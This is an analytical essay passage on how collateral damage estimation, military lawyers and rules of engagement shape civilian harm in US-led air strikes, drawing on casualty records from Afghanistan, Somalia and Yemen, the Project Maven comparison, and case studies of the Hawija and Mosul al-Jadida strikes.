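Strikes in Baghdad had to meet set criteria, and whoever set them may have already weighed proportionality. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes how higher commands write rules of engagement that limit which targets forces may attack and where. Weighing proportionality in advance better justifies quick approval of a strike on a rocket crew caught launching than on a house whose importance depends on who is inside.

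### Who speaks about military advantage?

According to the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, the commander is supposed to assess military advantage by considering how the attack would support the operation. But commanders can do this silently, so it may not appear in a log or in a lawyer's recollection.

None of the exchanges in Jones's article is mainly about whether a target was worth the harm. The closest is a case from Afghanistan, where a commander wanted to strike a convoy. The legal adviser told him, in terms the adviser called "crystal clear", that nobody had positively identified the target and that children were present. The commander disregarded the advice. The vehicles were carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting. The lawyer was right, but most of the argument concerned distinction rather than proportionality.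 Lawyers may also remember disputes about law better than they remember a commander talking about the plan.

Dill's work suggests that the meaning of military advantage may have become more flexible. Attackers who follow what she calls the logic of sufficiency strike only what contributes directly to the fighting, while those who follow the logic of efficiency also strike whatever would achieve their war aims sooner. A command post is a target under both logics, but a power station that supplies a capital city might be a target only under the logic of efficiency, if losing it would push the government to give in.

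Dill argues that the law prescribes sufficiency, yet American air warfare moved towards efficiency after Vietnam, while commanders were consulting the law more. In a summary for the Oxford Politics Blog, she attributes this to the law being vague enough for states to pursue a quick end to a war and still appear to comply. She reports finding this effect in the thinking and motives of Air Force commanders and operators.

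If she is right, lawyers can be present at every stage without limiting the military advantage a commander may claim. Deptula says one aim of his 1991 campaign was to paralyse Iraq's leadership. A planner could argue that striking almost any telephone exchange would contribute to that aim, and four casualties would seem few by comparison.

### Refusals and exceptions

In his article and his conversation with Levin, Jones does not describe any commander who turned down a low-estimate strike because the target was not important enough. Examples of strikes above the cutoff are easier to find, since Peter Gersten has described telephoning his superiors for permission to exceed it. None of these accounts gives a rate for such refusals or for strikes above the cutoff.

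A refusal rate would be hard to interpret in any case. Suppose analysts nominate a hundred targets, staff drop twenty and change the weapon or timing for thirty more, and the commander refuses two of the eighty that reach her. Her refusal rate of 2.5 percent makes her approval look automatic, although she and her staff stopped or changed 52 of the hundred attacks. A headquarters whose staff dropped and changed nothing could have the same refusal rate.

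One lawyer told Jones that he had given legal input on well over a thousand targeting operations in Afghanistan. It would be more informative to know how many of them staff redesigned because of a question he asked than how many he stopped.

### Weeks for some targets, seconds for others

Accounts of careful argument and accounts of routine clearance can both be accurate, because they often concern different kinds of strike. In deliberate targeting, lawyers have weeks or months and good access to intelligence. Jones found that in dynamic targeting their role was "extremely limited and sometimes non-existent". Lawyers described split-second decisions in the middle of the night, with little information. Platform's *Law and Urban Warfare* adds that collateral damage assessment and proportionality analysis are "technically present" in such strikes but "cut short in practice". Its wording is so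 close to Jones's that it should not count as independent confirmation.

Jones reports that about 85 percent of targets in the American-led campaign against Islamic State had been dynamic, rather than planned, since the campaign began in 2014. A lawyer who worked on planned strikes could truthfully describe long discussions, but that account would cover only about one target in seven.

Advisers who have time to question a strike may still not do so. Lawyers at Al Udeid described planned targeting as "groundhog day" and said they felt confident in the intelligence for those targets. A reviewer who has found no problems in two hundred target files may read the next one less closely. Repetition could lead reviewers in a calm office to treat the estimate as an approval, much as haste could in Baghdad.

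The lack of time can also be artificial. At Kunduz the first aircraft left to refuel, and Colonel Klein had to report "troops in contact" to get another. This meant that friendly forces were facing the enemy, but no friendly forces were there. Wilke shows that the false report also gave Klein authority to order a strike that superiors would normally have had to approve. Two jets reported to him at 1:08 a.m. and bombed the tankers at 1:49, which left enough time for a rough estimate of harm and a call to a superior.

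The pilots had doubts. One told the other, "Dude, we can't bomb that," and they agreed that they saw no imminent threat. They kept asking the ground controller about the drivers and offering to make a low pass, but they were much more guarded with him than with each other. They gave way when he insisted that everyone below was hostile. Someone who interviewed only the Germans might have concluded that nobody had objected.

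### American lawyers since 2025

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general of the army, navy and air force, the most senior uniformed lawyers in those services. He said he did not want them to be roadblocks to a president's orders.

These officers do not vet individual strikes, so their removal does not show how a captain at Al Udeid now answers a commander who asks whether he can go ahead. But Jones's interviews give a reason to worry, because a lawyer who must get along with the commander to stay in the room already has a motive to keep objections brief, and the dismissals may have strengthened it. The Air Force JAG Corps' *The JAG in the Arena* reminds lawyers that they need moral courage to ask hard questions when their clients are tense and focused on the outcome. Jones completed his research before the dismissals, so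 it cannot show how much has changed.

Retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said that his staff had built a system to strike more than a thousand dynamic targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran. Cory Simpson, who had advised Special Operations Command, was one of the former legal advisers Lyngaas interviewed for CNN in May 2026. He said that AI was "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs must decide. He expects the need for lawyers to grow at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it.

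Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. He said that commanders or their advisers must know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not software has sorted it. After a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on that intelligence and on the output of any AI system. A lawyer who sees only the finished recommendation will have trouble judging this before the strike.

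The same concern came up at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and describes none of them as a military lawyer. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. This fits the story of the paddles, where each strike had several human approvals. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

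Interviewers could usefully ask how many minutes a lawyer spends on each target. At fifteen minutes each, a thousand targets a day would need 250 hours of legal work, or 21 lawyers on twelve-hour shifts. At two minutes each, three lawyers would be enough. An army with the resources to strike a thousand targets a day can also employ 21 lawyers, so the time available for review depends partly on how many it chooses to assign.

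Faster software could give commanders more time to think. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that AI could shorten vetting and improve its accuracy. If a target will be in place for 40 minutes and the analysis takes 5 minutes instead of 30, the commander has 35 minutes left to consider it instead of 10. Commanders lose this extra time if their superiors fill it with more targets.

### Changing what the commander hears

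The simplest reform is to show the commander a range. An analyst could tell the command post "most likely four casualties, possibly one to eleven, with population figures two years old", which takes a few seconds longer to say than "four, low". In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, wants decision-makers to understand more about how analysts reach their judgments, including those used to assess proportionality. A single number encourages people to discuss certainty as a threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", a tendency Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*.

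The Kunduz strike shows how much uncertainty a single casualty estimate can leave out. After the strike, Klein's headquarters reported 56 dead, all Taliban. Nobody had counted bodies. The staff had calculated the figure by assuming that 70 people were present and that such bombs kill 80 percent of those nearby. Before the strike, the same assumptions would have given an estimate of zero civilian deaths if the informant was right that no civilians were there, and 56 if he was wrong about everyone. Even that range would have been too low, since the UN mission later counted 74 civilians among 109 dead, but it would have given a commander good reason to ask for the low pass.

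A range complicates the use of a cutoff. With a cutoff of ten, a strike with a range of one to eleven could count as low or high. Using the upper figure would protect civilians better but send many more strikes up the chain of command. Deptula would object to that, since he warns that "burdensome and onerous policy and bureaucracy" can threaten victory. Using the middle figure would reduce the range to a single number again.

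Commanders could also record why the target is worth the expected harm. In dynamic targeting, they could state the reason aloud instead of filling in a form, and the headquarters could record it, just as somebody recorded the radio traffic that let Wilke reconstruct the pilots' doubts. A commander might say, "This post is directing tonight's assault, and I accept up to eleven casualties to stop it." Commanders would soon learn stock phrases, so reviewers would have to sample the recordings and ask what supported the stated reasons. Recorded reasons would help clarify when an attack was unlawful, which the ICRC considers important even though it observes that suffering in war does not depend on whether an attack was lawful.

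A headquarters could also assign someone to argue against each strike. The pilots at Kunduz had the right objections but no recognised role in which to press them. A designated opponent would be expected to object, so would risk less by objecting. An intelligence officer who knows the target would be a better choice than the lawyer, and could ask what the enemy would lose and how soon it would recover. Most of the commanders Jones asked already regarded the strike as the lawyer's responsibility, and they might assume that a lawyer who ran out of objections had approved it.

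Troops under fire cannot wait for a debate, so any such rule would need an exception for emergencies. Klein's false report would have qualified for that exception. The opponent should therefore first ask whether there is an emergency.

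## Casualty records and the case that estimation brought restraint

Collateral damage estimates could reduce civilian deaths even if a headquarters treated every low estimate as an approval, because planners might use them to change the bomb, the hour or the aimpoint before the strike reached anyone responsible for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Casualty records should show any such reduction, but most do not separate it from the effect of the orders in force at the time.

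The argument for collateral damage estimation is that it makes ordinary staff look for civilians, change the plan of attack and refer hard cases to senior commanders, even when their own commander is not unusually conscientious.

In *Guest Post*, a summary of his research for Lawfare, the law professor Gregory McNeal complains that commentators go straight from identifying the target to proportionality, skipping the steps in between that reduce harm. In his example, a 1,000-pound bomb would kill everyone in two rooms of a building, while a smaller or buried one might spare the people in the second room. He concedes that such steps save nobody if the intelligence is wrong about who is in which room.

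Sarah Sewall, a former Pentagon official, makes the historical version of the argument in *Chasing Success* (2016), a book for the US Air Force's research institute. She writes that modern American-led air campaigns cause "surprisingly few civilian casualties" by the standards of earlier wars, and she credits political pressure rather than a moral awakening. Political leaders restricted bombing after civilian deaths in the 1990s, and the air force developed better tools and tactics partly to keep its freedom to operate. This self-interest makes the restraint easier to believe in, but the restraint could weaken if civilian deaths stopped leading to restrictions.

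### McNeal's one percent

McNeal also provides the strongest figures in the method's favour. He reports that in operations under Central Command, civilians were harmed in less than 1 percent of the pre-planned strikes that followed the estimation method. He attributes 70 percent of those cases to a failure of positive identification, 22 percent to weapon malfunctions, and 8 percent to a decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm.

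On these figures, fewer than 100 of every 10,000 such strikes would have harmed civilians. In fewer than 8 of the 10,000, a commander would have knowingly accepted that harm as proportionate. McNeal takes this as a sign that the process works well.

Limits on commanders' authority could explain much of this restraint, though. McNeal says that in Afghanistan around 2010, the Secretary of Defense or someone higher had to authorise any pre-planned strike expected to cause even one civilian casualty. In Iraq around 2005, the threshold was thirty. If many of the strikes in his data came from Afghanistan, commanders may have accepted so little harm because they lacked the authority to accept more. Neither his Lawfare article nor his summary of *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* gives the period or the number of strikes, so readers cannot use them to tell the two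 explanations apart.

The list of causes also has no category for cases that would test the estimate itself, in which the staff hit the right target with a working bomb but underestimated how many civilians were nearby. The three percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for such cases. Yet the method leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions, and its population figures are rough. Either these errors never hurt anyone, which is hard to believe, or whoever classified the cases put them under another heading.

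McNeal's figure covers only planned strikes that followed the method, and he acknowledges that in combat the process "cannot always be followed". It excludes strikes in support of troops under attack, which were a major source of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. An army could therefore keep its rate for planned strikes below 1 percent while most of the harm happened in emergencies.

There is also no comparison group. If 900 of 1,000 planned strikes hit isolated places with no civilians in range, those 900 would harm no civilians under any method. The estimate could have made a difference only in the other 100, so a rate of 1 percent across all 1,000 would mean that 10 percent of those 100 strikes harmed civilians. Judging the method would require knowing how many of the 100 would have harmed civilians without it.

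McNeal qualifies his claims with the phrase "assuming my statistics and description are accurate", and he calls the method only one tool in a wider system. His other evidence of restraint has little to do with calculation. He says air force leaders repeatedly assured pilots that they would not be disciplined for bringing all their bombs home, and backed pilots who declined to release a weapon even when a ground commander ordered it.

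### Orders and results in Afghanistan

In June 2009 an air force analysis office known as A9 tried to answer the growing criticism of air strikes in Afghanistan. It had mission reports for many strikes, but the military had not systematically collected information on civilian deaths, so the analysts asked Human Rights Watch for its data. According to Sewall, they matched 64 American air strikes between January 2006 and July 2008 to 25 incidents that the organisation had documented. They had no records for special operations forces or the army's helicopter gunships.

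The analysts found that air strikes and civilian casualties both rose when ground operations increased. They also found that attacks on buildings were much more likely to harm civilians than other attacks, presumably because aircrews cannot see who is inside. The air force had detailed tables of blast and fragmentation, but eight years into the war it had to learn this from a human rights group's casualty records.

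A special operations task force had similarly noticed that air strikes in support of ground troops were more likely to harm civilians when they hit compounds, the walled family homes of rural Afghanistan. The commander limited air strikes on compounds, and McNeal reports that the number of incidents "dramatically declined". The NATO-led force later applied the lesson across the country. In his tactical directive of July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal told the force's troops to restrict air strikes on residential compounds and to consider withdrawing from a fight instead.

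United Nations counts of civilians killed by air strikes fell over the following year, even though the number of foreign troops was growing and the A9 analysts had found that casualties rose with ground operations. This doesn't prove that the directive caused the fall, since the fighting and the other rules also changed. But the directive covered the situation in which estimates are weakest, a hurried strike on a building whose occupants nobody has counted. Commanders who obeyed it avoided bombing such buildings, so they didn't need a better estimate of who was inside.

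Sewall and Larry Lewis then led the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010, which examined the NATO-led force and recommended changes to the American military. Sewall says her field research in Afghanistan showed that many measures helped both civilians and troops, although officers often assume that protecting civilians must put their own troops at greater risk. This supports the favourable case in one respect, because staff have less reason to look for ways around the procedure if restraint does little to hinder the mission.

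*Rethinking the drone war* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) considers civilian casualties in Afghanistan together with mission success. CNA (2014), the research organisation where Lewis worked, argues that killing civilians makes American counterterrorism less effective overall. Lewis also reported in 2013 that drone strikes in Afghanistan had been more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft over the same period. Most people would have expected the opposite, because a drone can watch a house for hours. Both kinds of aircraft came under the same estimation method, which suggests that the difference came from how crews trained and how commanders used the aircraft.

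The political scientist Neta Crawford linked a steep rise in Afghan civilian deaths from air strikes to the relaxation of the American rules of engagement in 2017. The Joint Chiefs' method remained in use throughout, although the cutoff value disappeared from doctrine in 2018. Because the method stayed much the same, it cannot explain why deaths fell after 2009 and rose after 2017.

Estimation might still have kept both numbers lower than they would otherwise have been. American aircraft also released several times as many weapons in 2019 as in 2016, so the rise in total deaths does not show that each strike had become more dangerous. Looser orders can lead to more deaths just by allowing more strikes, even if staff estimate the collateral damage from each one as carefully as before.

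*Double Standards* (2021) examines the same problem in Pakistan, looking at how far the Obama administration's requirement of "near certainty" that no civilians would die reduced deaths from drone strikes. Earlier scholars had used the same data to support opposite answers. Anyone measuring the effect of estimation software would face the same difficulty, and a further one because officials announce software updates less often than orders.

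### Counts from the ground

A low civilian casualty rate is accurate only if someone noticed the harm that occurred. For a survey published in The New York Times Magazine in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited bomb sites in northern Iraq and interviewed residents. They found that a far larger share of coalition air strikes had killed civilians than the coalition acknowledged.

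The survey doesn't refute McNeal directly. It covered a later war, and many of the strikes were urgent, while he counted only planned strikes that followed the method. The towns and districts where Khan and Gopal worked may also not have been typical of the campaign. But they avoided the main weakness of military records by visiting sites whether or not anyone had already complained about a death.

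Other comparisons show the same gap. For 2018, the United States admitted 42 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars found credible local reports of more than 800. In Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilians killed in 37 incidents since 2007. American forces had confirmed five deaths in five incidents. If Airwars is right about all 37, the official record contains about one harmful incident in seven. A recorded rate of 1 percent would then mean a true rate of about 7 percent, although nobody knows whether the same correction applies to McNeal's strikes.

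Part of the gap comes from different standards of proof. Airwars rates a claim "fair" when it has two or more credible sources and the American military probably or certainly carried out an attack (The Intercept, 2020). Africa Command, the American headquarters responsible for Somalia, asks whether the evidence shows it was more likely than not responsible. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command used this standard in 2026 to reject reports of 10 to 12 deaths near a Somali town, without saying whether it had interviewed witnesses.

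"More likely than not" is a reasonable test for a single accusation but a poor way to estimate a total. If a headquarters receives ten reports and judges each to have a 40 percent chance of being true, it will confirm none, although about four are probably true. Airwars' standard can produce an overcount if local sources repeat each other's mistakes or count a fighter as a civilian.

The outside records can also show where estimates need attention. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 air operations, based on Airwars data, which found that strikes at night or in the early morning caused especially many civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, pointed out that a target and his family are both easier to find at home at those hours. Striking at night makes sense for an office block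 but can be the worst choice for a house. A careful analyst would see this difference in the population tables, but a commander who assumed that night strikes are generally safer might miss it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what happened after Project Maven reached Somalia. American special forces at Baledogle air base received the project's image-recognition software in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whom Shabibi (2026) cites in *Maven's dawn*. Developers had first trained the software's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Airwars compared its records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures, and the deaths per strike can be calculated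 from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

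Chance alone could explain the change in the share of harmful strikes. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers that small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of about 4 percentage points to an increase of about 17.

Before that, orders had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, according to The War Horse, forces had to certify the target's identity and make sure the strike would not injure or kill civilian bystanders. The new rules loosened these requirements, and the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Forces also used more private contractors.

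The number of strikes jumped from April, eight months before Maven arrived. SpaceWar (2019) reports Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. If Airwars counted strikes similarly, around half of its 64 "before" strikes took place under the looser rules. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly isolate the change in orders or the change in software. In one incident that Amnesty blamed on the broader mandate, three farmers died as they slept near their fields in November 2017, a month before the software arrived.

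Airwars and The Intercept do not claim that Maven caused the increase. They say other factors contributed, and that measuring AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. They say more firmly that they found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. That conclusion is fair, but the figures would also be compatible with a modest benefit that looser orders had outweighed.

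Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". It offered no casualty figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

The early version of Maven also detected objects in video rather than estimating collateral damage. By Manson's account, its accuracy was below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent, in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models had been trained on its landscape. Such software could protect civilians by spotting people an analyst had missed, or endanger them by identifying more targets to attack. Neither effect would show whether the blast radii and population tables used in collateral damage estimates were accurate.

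### Two campaigns in Yemen

Yemen comes closer to a comparison in which the orders changed while the tools stayed the same. The Biden administration bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, from January 2024 until January 2025. The Trump administration resumed the bombing in March 2025 for about seven weeks. Airwars counted nearly as many civilian deaths from those seven weeks of bombing as from all American attacks in Yemen over the previous 23 years, including the whole Biden campaign.

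American staff are unlikely to have lost the ability to estimate casualties in the two months between the campaigns, but the choice of targets had changed. The first campaign concentrated on missiles, drones and their launch sites, while the second also targeted Houthi leaders and economic sites such as a fuel port. The people approving strikes also had more freedom. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that soon after January 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside designated war zones.

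The investigation of 884 operations fits this account. It found that in the first months of Trump's second term, American air operations killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president it examined. It linked the overall toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The ratio depends on how investigators classify unidentified dead men, and the figures stop in May 2025.

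The Yemen campaigns suggest that estimation alone does not hold casualties down once leaders choose targets in cities and allow more harm, but they don't show that the estimates were useless. Staff may have predicted the deaths quite accurately and a commander may have accepted them, or staff may have predicted far too few. These are different failures, and telling them apart requires the estimates as well as the number of dead.

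### Why errors go uncorrected

Suppose an analyst estimates that a house is empty, but the bomb kills a family of five inside. The aircraft's camera shows only rubble, so the headquarters records no civilian deaths and the estimate appears to have been correct.

If the analyst estimates five casualties in another house and the camera again shows only rubble, the estimate looks too high, whether or not anyone died inside. Staff who corrected their tables from video alone would lower the cautious estimates and trust the ones that had missed people, which could make the method more dangerous than if they had never checked the results.

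Military inquiries should catch some of these errors, but they usually start only when someone reports a death. RAND researchers who reviewed the Pentagon's handling of civilian casualties for Congress in 2022 criticised how it investigated reports of harm and how little it learned from them. After a strike in Somalia in April 2018, Africa Command announced that no civilians had died, then admitted a year later that a woman and a child had been killed (The Intercept, 2019). The internal inquiry, later published by The Intercept (2023), found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. An inquiry that stops there treats the deaths as bad luck, when they may be evidence that the procedures need to change.

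Africa Command stopped giving casualty assessments to reporters in the spring of 2025, saying this was temporary while the new administration settled its policy. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reported that the command was still omitting them from its announcements more than a year later, and counted at least 207 American strikes in Somalia since Trump's return, against 48 under Biden. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that in early 2026 Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Central Command strikes a thousand targets a day, so one person can check few of the results.

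Restoring the staff would not be enough without records of which tools were used. In early February 2024, American airstrikes in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, among others. Weeks later, a senior official credited AI with helping to identify the targets of those strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). But Central Command's spokesperson told Airwars that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process. Perhaps the software helped with some targets but not the one where the student died. Without a log for each strike, neither the military nor its critics can compare strikes that used a tool with strikes that did not.

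### How to measure the tool's own effect

The easiest improvement would be to keep every version of the estimate. Staff often begin with one bomb and end with a smaller one, and the difference between the two estimates is a rough measure of how much the procedure reduced expected casualties. If the first plans for a set of strikes had an average estimate of six casualties and the approved plans an average of two, the changes would have reduced estimated casualties by four per strike.

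Casualty counts on the ground would show whether this is right. If investigators found an average of three casualties per strike, the final estimates were too low by a third of the true number. If the first estimates were too low in the same proportion, the original plans would have caused nine casualties per strike, and the changes saved six. But an experienced officer might have chosen the smaller bomb without any software, in which case the software caused only part of the reduction. Reviewers could test this by asking officers to choose a weapon before they see the estimate.

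Investigators should choose which strikes to check at random. The military has released more than a thousand assessments of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria, which Airwars has been reviewing. They are valuable for learning how strikes go wrong, but each began with an allegation, so they cannot be used to calculate the rate of harm across all strikes. A random sample of 200 strikes would contain about two harmful ones if McNeal's 1 percent were right, and about forty if the rate were one in five, as Airwars found in Somalia. Even a rough survey could distinguish these rates. Where investigators could not reach a site, they could telephone local hospitals, relatives and officials, or compare satellite images with burial records.

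An army could separate the effect of estimation software from the effect of orders by introducing a new version at some headquarters before others, choosing them at random and keeping the rules of engagement the same for all. The other headquarters would keep using the existing version, so none would have to go without one. If 20 percent of strikes harmed civilians under the old version and 10 percent under the new one, about 200 strikes in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, if each strike were independent. Strikes from the same headquarters resemble one another, so more strikes would be needed.

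If harm were as rare as McNeal reports, the test would be much harder. Detecting a fall from 1 percent to half a percent would take about 4,700 strikes in each group, and every strike would need a reliable count on the ground. The army would also have to compare total casualties, in case the headquarters with the new software used the time it saved to order more strikes.

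## Investigations of individual strikes

Casualty records show how often strikes harm civilians, but an investigator with the file on a single strike can find out which part of the estimate was wrong. For each of four strikes between 2015 and 2026, this section examines what harm the staff expected, what happened, which input was wrong, and whether a commander could have caught the error by questioning the estimate.

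| Strike | Intended target | Civilian harm expected | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, Iraq, June 2015 | Car bomb factory | No casualties at night | At least 70 |
| Mosul al-Jadida, Iraq, March 2017 | Two snipers | Damage to one floor of a house, with no known civilians inside | At least 105 |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, August 2021 | Suspected car bomber | None | 10 |
| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Naval base next to a school | No published estimate | About 170, according to Iranian officials |

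### Hawija

Shortly after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a group of warehouses in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State turned armoured vehicles into car bombs. The explosives stored there blew up and wrecked the surrounding district. The American inquiry (*Executive Summary*, 2015) counted 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged, but found that the strike had complied with the law of war. The Dutch public learned who had dropped the bombs only in 2019, from journalists. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, then spent more than four years reconstructing the strike.

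American staff had first planned to use five 500-pound bombs. The commission inferred that this plan produced a result of "CDE 5 High", which exceeded the coalition's casualty cutoff of zero. The staff switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound bombs with casings that throw fewer fragments. The new estimate was one casualty by day (the guard at the site) and none at night, so a night attack now counted as "low". The staff still expected to damage other commercial buildings, which stood 12 to 15 metres away.

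Two Dutch pilots at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar could refuse the mission by playing a "red card". When they received a plan to attack at 9 p.m., they objected that people would be outdoors at that hour to escape the heat, and one of them was also concerned about worshippers walking home from a mosque through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted because he would have to reschedule a tanker aircraft, but he agreed to midnight. The pilots objected even though the estimate for a night attack was already zero, because they had noticed that 9 p.m. was not "night" in the sense the estimate assumed.

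They did not question the stored explosives in the same way. The American method leaves secondary explosions to the commander's judgment. The two pilots told the commission that they had made no additional assessment of the risk. The commander of the Dutch detachment first said much the same, but said in a second interview that the Dutch had made their own assessment "because we always make one". According to DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020), documents released that year show that military chiefs went ahead despite being told that the impact could exceed the official estimate. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* adds that a red card holder knew this too. These accounts can be reconciled, because an officer can know that the estimate omits secondary explosions without assessing how much damage they might add.

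A rough calculation would have shown that the explosives in the factory could spread damage much farther than a single bomb. The Intercept (2022) cites military documents that reportedly put the explosives at more than 18,000 kilograms. A standard American 500-pound bomb contains about 87 kilograms of explosive, so the factory held as much explosive as about 200 such bombs. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so the explosion would have reached about six times as far as one bomb. If the staff had guessed only a tenth of the true amount, they would still have calculated a reach nearly three times that of one bomb. Homemade explosives are often weaker than military ones, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

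Before the Dutch airstrike in Hawija, the staff did not know the quantity of explosives at the site, but they had good reason to expect a large one. Analysts had detected homemade explosives there about six times in April and May. The CIA confirmed the target but warned of possible collateral damage because of "the adjacent residential neighbourhood". One of the Dutch pilots remembered no residential area within a few hundred metres and could not recall anyone mentioning the CIA. The Netherlands was not in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, so its officers saw only part of the American file. NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths* summarises the commission's conclusion that the strike involved calculated risks and relied heavily on limited American intelligence.

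The estimate also relied on weak information about the population. Displaced families were living in the industrial zone, but the staff seem to have expected its workshops to be empty after dark. The commission could not establish how long anyone had watched the area or whether they had looked at civilian life around the factory. It found few sources on the estimate. The detachment commander recalled an earlier version with at least five expected casualties, but the other officers contradicted him, and the commission found that his account did not fit its evidence.

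Unusually, the file contains a written statement of the military advantage. The American board that approved the target judged that destroying the factory would "moderately degrade" Islamic State's ability to build car bombs for its offensive around Bayji. A moderate advantage easily justifies an attack expected to hurt nobody, but dozens of deaths are much harder to justify. In the grid Wright proposed, a moderate advantage does not justify substantial harm.

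The staff counted the explosives in the factory when they described the target's value but left them out when they estimated the harm. The explosives belonged in both assessments, because they made the factory worth destroying and also made bombing it very dangerous for its neighbours. A commander could have noticed the omission without technical knowledge by asking what made the factory worth attacking.

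After the strike, Central Command's chief of targets insisted that his staff had followed the rules. In an email quoted by The Intercept, he wrote that his "targeteers" had spent hours working on the estimate. They probably had, but they spent that time on the effects of the bombs themselves, which hardly mattered. The heavy bomb was a dud, and the huge explosion came as soon as the first small bomb hit. Choosing smaller bombs reduced the estimate to zero without removing the main danger.

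Dutch prosecutors closed their own inquiry because they concluded that nobody could have foreseen disproportionate harm "as a result of the effect of the weapons used on the military target". If they considered only the bombs and not the stockpile, their reasoning has the same gap as the estimate. During the campaign, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry had told colleagues not to adopt rigid rules for the estimate, as the Americans did, because they might come to treat proportionality too automatically, "as a kind of calculation model", when it was an ethical judgment.

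The Dutch team was also badly placed to question American intelligence. Its lawyer moved from Jordan to Qatar only after the strike, and it had no intelligence specialist in Qatar until 2016. Denmark sent both a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish officer told the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija that when Denmark refused missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer thought the evidence was poor. This is a reason to have an intelligence officer as well as a lawyer question proposed strikes.

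The Dutch defence minister at the time, Jeanine Hennis, repeatedly misinformed parliament about the Hawija airstrike, as DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports. The Dutch government apologised and promised reforms in March 2025, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*.

### Mosul al-Jadida

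On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi troops advancing through the al-Jadida district of Mosul came under fire from two snipers on the upper floor of a house and asked the coalition for an air strike. Air Force Times (2017) reports that an officer at a coalition headquarters in Erbil approved it, and an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb. The house collapsed on the people sheltering below.

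In *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, the American account of the strike, air force general Isler (2017) concluded that the bomb had killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had hidden at the back of the house. The collapse killed 101 civilians inside and four next door. Another 36 people may have been there, but he found too little evidence to say what had happened to them.

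The staff had chosen a delayed fuze and expected the effects to stay on the upper floor. Later analysis suggested that the bomb alone would have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building. The hidden explosives weighed more than four times as much as the charge in the bomb, and investigators found residues that could not have come from the bomb. The crater was also in the wrong place for the bomb to have caused it. If these findings are right, the blast model was accurate, but two of its inputs were wrong because nobody knew about the explosives or the civilians.

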